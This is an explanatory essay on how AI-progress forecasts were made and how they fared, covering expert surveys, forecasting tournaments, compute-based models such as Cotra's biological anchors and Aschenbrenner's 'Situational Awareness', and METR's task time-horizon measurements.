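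Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, provided an early model for these surveys. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
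| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

Three of the four groups gave 2048 or later, although writers often cite the overall date of 2040. The AGI researchers made the overall date earlier because they were the largest group and the most likely to reply. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, as Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never", which 28 people did when asked for a date with 90 percent probability.

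Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found the same kind of difference at three conferences in 2018. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of the two general AI conferences.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites everyone who published at leading AI conferences in the previous year to take its surveys, regardless of their interest in AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which went to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts widened the pool to six conferences and journals and offered respondents $50 each.

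The surveys' response rates were 21 percent in 2016, 17 percent in 2022 and about 15 percent in 2023. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unworried by AI had ignored the invitation. The organisers tried to prevent this by revealing little about the survey's content beforehand, and when they compared respondents with non-respondents, they found that most groups had replied at similar rates. This makes bias by age or country less likely, but people of the same age and country can still differ in how much they expect of AI.

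For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a type of smooth curve, to these three points to estimate the respondent's probability for every other year. It then averages all respondents' probabilities for each year. The group's even-odds date is the year this average reaches 50 percent.

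Suppose five researchers put the probability of a milestone by 2045 at 95, 90, 30, 20 and 15 percent. The average is 50 percent, so 2045 becomes the group's even-odds date, although three of the five think the milestone probably won't happen by then. If AI Impacts used the median instead, the group's probability for 2045 would be 30 percent.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 AI Impacts reanalysis, Tom Adamczewski found that this choice between mean and median changes the results a lot, while using more flexible curves hardly changes them. He had very little confidence that the median was better, but he was much more confident that reports of the survey should show how widely individual answers range, which a single headline date conceals.

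### Results from 2016 to 2024

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone that covers every task. A smaller group of respondents gets the question about full automation of labor, which covers every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
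| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their forecast later, from 2062 to 2076. The 13-year shift came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also invited authors from more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The forecast date for a 10 percent chance of HLMI was 2027 in the 2023 survey, two years earlier than in 2022.

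Expectations for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 had their forecast dates move earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move than the date for HLMI. Even so, the researchers seem to have revised their general view of AI more than their expectations of what it would do next.

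The fourth round followed in December 2024, and AI Impacts reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The forecast for at least one task, however, moved later. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem by about 2050. In December 2024, the median date was about 2054.

### What the 69-year gap reveals about framing

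Respondents got one of the two questions at random, so the 69-year gap between the two dates forecast in 2023 must come from the questions, not from differences between the people who answered each one.

Respondents who got the occupations question had first given dates for four specific jobs and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Answers depend heavily on whether the last few percent of tasks are included. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90 percent of current human tasks within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50 years. In the AI Impacts survey, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major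 disruption, so some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for a war or a collapse.

The form of the answer also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year in which a milestone reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent probability. It asks the other half for the probability of the milestone happening within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50 percent chance within 34. This 17-year difference is slightly larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give as the usual size of such effects. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, and AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

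Dates as late as 2116 are also partly a product of the fitted curves. The fixed periods usually end at 50 years, so if a respondent thinks full automation is less than 50 percent likely by then, the date when it reaches 50 percent comes from the curve and not directly from the respondent's answers.

Adamczewski suggests combining the answers to both questions and is moderately confident that this would be an improvement. The combined date would be later than 2047, the date most people quote. The change between rounds is more trustworthy than either date because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. Even the later of the two HLMI results in 2023, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined result from the year before.

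### Dates for single tasks

None of the surveys' forecast dates for HLMI can be checked yet, but AI has since done several of the individual tasks in the surveys. AI Impacts counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system to do it in less than a year. A task can therefore be feasible before any system has done it, so the dates in the last column, if anything, make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

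| Task | Round | Even-odds date | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2022 | About 2027 | 2023 or 2024 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

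The Python forecast comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of what different groups of experts expect. A year later the researchers had moved the date to 2025, which was still slightly late. They changed their forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel by more. In 2016 they expected it by 2049, and by 2023 they expected it by about 2030, according to AI Impacts.

The largest known error concerns open mathematical problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the researchers' median forecast from December 2024 with the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published 21 months later (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd, who writes about AI for a general audience, had given only a 7 percent chance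 of such a solution by the end of 2027.

The researchers expected written reasoning later than it arrived. Laundry is the exception in the table because they expected physical dexterity too soon, which suggests that they were not pessimistic about everything.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Researchers who answer a survey lose nothing by being wrong. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts from people who did. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored about 7 percent. Another was MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects. These were the results after one year:

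| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising what people do in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters had expected AI to score 52 percent on MATH in 2025, so AI made almost four years of predicted progress in one. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high when he first saw it. Progress was slower than forecast on a test of how well systems resist deliberately altered images. The forecasts erred in both directions, but the large errors were on language models.

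The MATH result also involved some luck. The score of 50.3 percent came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on scientific and mathematical text, which Google announced on the day the question closed. Google's paper listed 6.9 percent as the best previously published result. If Google had waited another day, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic, even though AI's ability would have been the same. A single deadline is a crude test of a forecast, but Steinhardt's forecasters were badly wrong about the overall pace of progress.

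### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT was released. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally in mixed teams whose members tried to persuade one another.

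Prizes for questions about the next few years depended on accuracy. The organisers could not score accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so they paid participants for predicting what other participants would say. This method, reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about distant events, but it also rewards them for anticipating a consensus that may be wrong. The institute also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments, but the arguments persuaded few people. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

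Four of the questions about AI had resolved by mid-2025. The institute later worked out how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
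| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. That is gold-medal standard, which the median superforecaster had expected AI to reach in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

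Specialists outside the tournament did little better. In a public disagreement in early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the same milestone an 8 percent chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could advance abruptly, gave it at least 16 percent.

### Why skill in geopolitics did not carry over

Superforecasters earned the title mostly by predicting events such as elections, wars and treaties months ahead. A good starting point for such predictions is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. In any given month, governments rarely fall and borders rarely move, so a forecaster who leans towards "no change" will usually be right.

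This habit made the 2022 AI forecasts too low. No system had come close to an Olympiad medal, and the recent record of most benchmarks covered years when developers spent far less on training, so base rates from that period implied slower progress than was already under way. Google published its jump on MATH during the tournament's first weeks, yet the superforecasters still gave less than a 10 percent chance to the score that AI later reached.

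They also gave too little weight to exponential trends. If the best score on a benchmark doubles every year, it might rise from 3 percent to 12 in two years. A forecaster who adds another nine points for the next two years expects 21 percent, but continued doubling gives 48. Todd says his own forecasts were too slow partly because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. Doubling cannot continue all the way to 100 percent, so forecasters have to judge when growth will slow, but a straight-line forecast is usually wrong well before then.

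Limited knowledge of AI explains some of the superforecasters' error, since the tournament's experts gave more than twice as much probability to the actual outcomes. The superforecasters also underestimated how fast the computation used in training would grow, as 80,000 Hours notes. In a related survey, 33 of them gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048, using a definition from the platform Metaculus that includes some robotics. Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who have studied AI closely, gave about 28 percent by 2030 on the same definition. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the field, since Samotsvety answered in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and its members may have started studying AI because they already expected a great deal from it.

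Four questions are a small sample for judging the superforecasters, and these four were arguably almost the same question, because MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depended on whether language models would learn to reason through long problems. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a joint chance of about one in 32,000, which would be strong evidence of poor forecasting. If one breakthrough was enough to produce all four, the joint chance could have been as high as 2.3 percent, or one in 43, and a good forecaster will sometimes miss that badly. Across the tournament's resolved questions on all subjects, the superforecasters did about as well as the experts.

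Forecasting accuracy over one to three years is also weak evidence of who is right on AGI. In the tournament, accuracy on the early questions had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found similarly that, in a later survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to machines that can do every job.

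This defence works better for the 2021 and 2022 forecasts than for the AI researchers' answer in December 2024. The superforecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT was released. The researchers had watched language models beat expectations for two years, yet still predicted that a solution to a famous mathematical problem was three decades away.

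## 2020 to 2024: Forecasts from computing power

The surveys and tournaments of this period asked people for dates and let them choose how to reach them. Other forecasters based their models on compute, the measurable amount of calculation that developers use to train an AI system. Each assumption in these models was a separate number, so critics could later work out which ones were wrong.

In a 2022 guide, Epoch AI gave several reasons for basing forecasts on compute. Many deep-learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them. Training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms for recognising images had become only 44 times as efficient since 2012. Unlike the quality of data or design, compute also has a standard unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single calculation such as adding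 or multiplying two numbers.

### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers had also found that more compute improves language models in a regular way. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and its average error is called the loss. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. The usual form is:

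L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

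If a is 0.3, giving a model ten times as many parameters halves the error from its limited size, and halving that error again takes another tenfold increase. Steady gains therefore require exponential growth in size. Enlarging the model alone eventually stops helping, because the error from limited data remains.

With such a formula, a developer can estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it, but not when the model will be able to write a working program or prove a theorem. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, it succeeds 54 percent of the time. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability, and the scaling law does not give the number of steps in a useful task.

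### Cotra's biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was the most influential forecast based on computing power. Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it.

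That question has no single answer, so she used six possible answers, which she called biological anchors. Two of them count computation directly. One counts the computation in a person's brain from birth to age 32, and the other counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. For the second, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

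The other four anchors start from the brain's processing speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about as many operations per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the amount of data a person takes in during one second, which for text is three or four words. She multiplied this by the number of subjective seconds of training, which depends on the model's size and its "effective horizon length", roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One second of data is enough for predicting the next word, but judging a change to a model that manages long projects might take months of data.

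| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
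| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six were much too low. For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020.

She then estimated how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. For each year, the model adds up the probabilities of all the compute requirements that a developer could afford by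 then.

The result was an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her best guess for the chance by 2036 was 18 percent, but it ranged from 2 percent with conservative settings to 45 percent with aggressive ones, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

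In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had pictured a system that could do almost all remote work, including science. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because such a system would soon help to build the rest. She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, an error equal to about eight years of price falls at her assumed rate.

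A 2022 scaling result, by contrast, raised the amount of compute that Cotra's model required. Cotra had assumed, from earlier research, that the amount of training data (D) should grow as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. Researchers at DeepMind found that it should grow in direct proportion to N. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a tenfold larger model would need 100 times the compute instead of 63. Some readers objected that a better training recipe could only bring advanced AI closer, which is right if the goal is a particular level of performance, but Cotra's model fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain.

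### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers get better performance from the same hardware. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the amount of compute used by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's to reach the same performance, each FLOP this year counts as three of last year's.

*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) used Epoch AI's estimates that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about three. At the lower compute estimate, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year. The table shows what happens if one or both growth factors are half as large.

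| Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Growth over four years | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 20,736× | 4.6 years |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 1,296× | 6.4 years |
| 4× | 1.5× | 6× | 1,296× | 6.4 years |
| 2× | 1.5× | 3× | 81× | 10.5 years |

Halving either annual growth factor cuts effective compute after four years to one-sixteenth of what it would have been, but delays the 100,000-fold increase by less than two years. Halving both delays it by almost six years.

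This arithmetic explains most of the error in Cotra's dates. Her long-run assumptions about prices, algorithms and spending combine to give growth of about 2.5 times a year. Her medium-horizon requirement is 100 billion times GPT-3's compute. Growth of 2.5 times a year would reach that in 28 years, in 2048, which is close to her median, while growth of 12 times a year would reach it in ten years, in 2030. This is only a rough reconstruction, because the full model had faster growth before 2025 and limits later on.

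Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). She had assumed that efficiency would improve about 30 percent a year, but later estimates put it at about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70 percent a year. She assumed a lower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work towards it directly, as they can with a narrow benchmark. Later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones such as image recognition. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

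Alexander thinks that correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations. Crox's calculation only partly supports him. Crox updated a 2023 model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy that extended Cotra's framework to include AI's contribution to its own development. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. Using Epoch AI's faster growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The date moved to late 2028 only when Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, a figure he called hard to ground empirically. His final average, after he allowed for growth to slow, was 2030.

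### What the critics got right

Other critics had found weaknesses in Cotra's model before the new data arrived. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that its elaborate structure depended on a few poorly supported numbers, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates, which made the final distribution too narrow. According to Alexander, the distribution gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

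Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He thought that comparisons with brains and evolution were of little use for estimating what AI would need, and that researchers would find a new approach long before 2050 if the current one proved too slow. Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but Alexander replies that no new approach was necessary, because progress has come from larger training runs and better algorithms, much as Cotra expected.

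The quality of the anchors themselves is harder to judge. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest largely cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computing requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can measure the true requirement until somebody trains such a system. The corrected model agrees with many current forecasts, but this is weak support, because those forecasts could also be wrong and some of the forecasters used the same framework.

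### "Situational Awareness"

The best-known application of effective compute is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, a year.

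| Growth in orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner counted "unhobbling" separately, his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or using software tools. His evidence included METR's tests of how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own. The basic version of GPT-4 completed 5 percent of one set of tasks. Further training raised this to 20 percent, and better training and tools later brought it to nearly 40 percent.

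To translate effective compute into ability, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also wrote, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", by which he meant automating essentially all jobs people can do remotely.

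He also warned that the uncertainty was large. For example, developers were running short of text to train on, and repeating the same text many times brings almost no further benefit. His evidence supported the word "plausible" much better than "on course", since the growth in compute was a measured trend, unlike the comparison with schoolchildren.

An audit in June 2025 checked his numbers after one year and found that the evidence roughly supported his pace. Big technology companies planned to invest about $320 billion that year, slightly above his path. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used more training compute than his trend implied, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had probably used less. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with 300,000 on his path. For algorithms, the audit could only narrow growth to between 0.2 and 0.8 orders of magnitude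 a year, which is an annual improvement of anywhere from 60 percent to more than 500 percent. His figure falls within that wide range.

In *How did Leo do?*, Harris (2026) reviewed Aschenbrenner's broader claims and judged revenue to be the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. Harris had Anthropic's Claude do most of the analysis and Google's Gemini criticise it, so the review is best treated as a starting point. A reader of Harris's post built a separate scorecard and marked the growth of abilities, effective compute and investment as on track. The reader left open Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AGI by 2027 and of a US government project to build it.

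The one claim the scorecard marked as wrong was Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would fall behind as companies kept their best methods secret. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) put the best open model 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity, a gap too small to count as the decline he predicted. Some readers thought the verdict too harsh, because the very best models are still closed.

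### Which trends have held

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, shows that several inputs have grown faster than these forecasts assumed.

| Input | Measured growth per year | Earlier assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5×, since 2020 | Aschenbrenner: 3.2× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | Cotra: 1.4× after 2025 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49×, since 2023 | Cotra: 1.3× |

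The rows are consistent, since spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.49 times the compute per dollar buys about 5.2 times the compute. Data centres have also caught up with Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected a cluster equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and the Colossus 2 site in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million.

The fivefold growth in training compute is an average since 2020, so it does not show how fast compute grew in 2026. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even Aschenbrenner's slower trend would have reached about 8 × 10^26 by then. Developers publish few details, so larger runs may exist, but growth may also have slowed.

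Growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training compute can outpace chip supply for a while if developers use a larger share of the chips or train for longer. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their maximum economic length, about nine months, around 2027.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to check because the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods. Epoch AI's November update gives no growth rate for it, so the threefold yearly improvement in the worked example is an older estimate. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence that this rate held through 2026.

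### From inputs to abilities

The main objection to all these forecasts is that they rely on judgement to get from compute to abilities. Cotra had to choose her anchors, and Aschenbrenner relied on an analogy with schooling. Such judgements can also lead forecasters to underestimate progress. When researchers introduced the MATH benchmark in 2021, they concluded from how scores rose with model size that larger models and budgets alone would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning, but the best score passed 50 percent the next year.

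Defenders of the method reply that overall ability has risen steadily along with effective compute, even if single abilities are hard to predict. Their best evidence is a composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks with a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Each AI system gets one number for ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI then finds the values that best reproduce all the known results:

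expected score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The function S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, so a system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because some systems have taken both old and new tests, the index can put the tests on the same scale and keep rising after a benchmark becomes too easy. The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between index scores have meaning.

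The highest ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by only 6 points a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, each tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of about 9 points for ordinary models and about 20 for reasoning models. Extrapolating the earlier relationship would have predicted less than half the progress that followed.

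The steady rise is evidence that inputs help to predict abilities. Sarma and colleagues agree that scaling laws and compute trends are useful for forecasting, but warn that nobody has independently validated the most influential models built on them. Checking ability against effective compute is a particularly weak test, because researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how well the resulting systems perform. When a new method raises scores without using more compute, they record the gain as growth in effective compute, which tends to make the two rise together.

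## March 2025 onward: Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can finish

A forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise another 14 points gives little idea of what AI will then be able to do. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimated each AI system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and forecasters often extend the trend to estimate when AI will handle tasks that take people weeks or months.

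### How METR calculates a time horizon

The original 170 tasks take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script. It takes about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to get a roughly 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times without human help, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure.

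AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped logistic curve to each system's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

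Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. The curve then gives these success rates:

| Task length for a person | 15 minutes | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

This system's 80 percent horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work alone. According to METR's regularly updated web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person when they succeed. A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on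 about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The measured trend

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Across all the leading systems in between, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed between models. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. The later reasoning model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, and its most common failure was giving up too early.

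The evidence for the growth rate is stronger than the evidence for any one system's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that were easy for AI given their length, every system's horizon would be too long, but the ratios between horizons would be roughly right.

The o3 result was above the long-run trend, an early sign that growth had sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released that January, expanded the set to 228 tasks and found a larger speed-up:

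| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR did not retest the systems from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns. The columns differ mostly because the tasks changed. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but a different choice of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

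Estimates for short periods also rest on only a few systems. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Both figures are longer than METR's later estimates for the period since 2024, but they show growth speeding up.

These are the most recent leading systems that METR measured on the version 1.1 tasks:

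| System | Month METR added it | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

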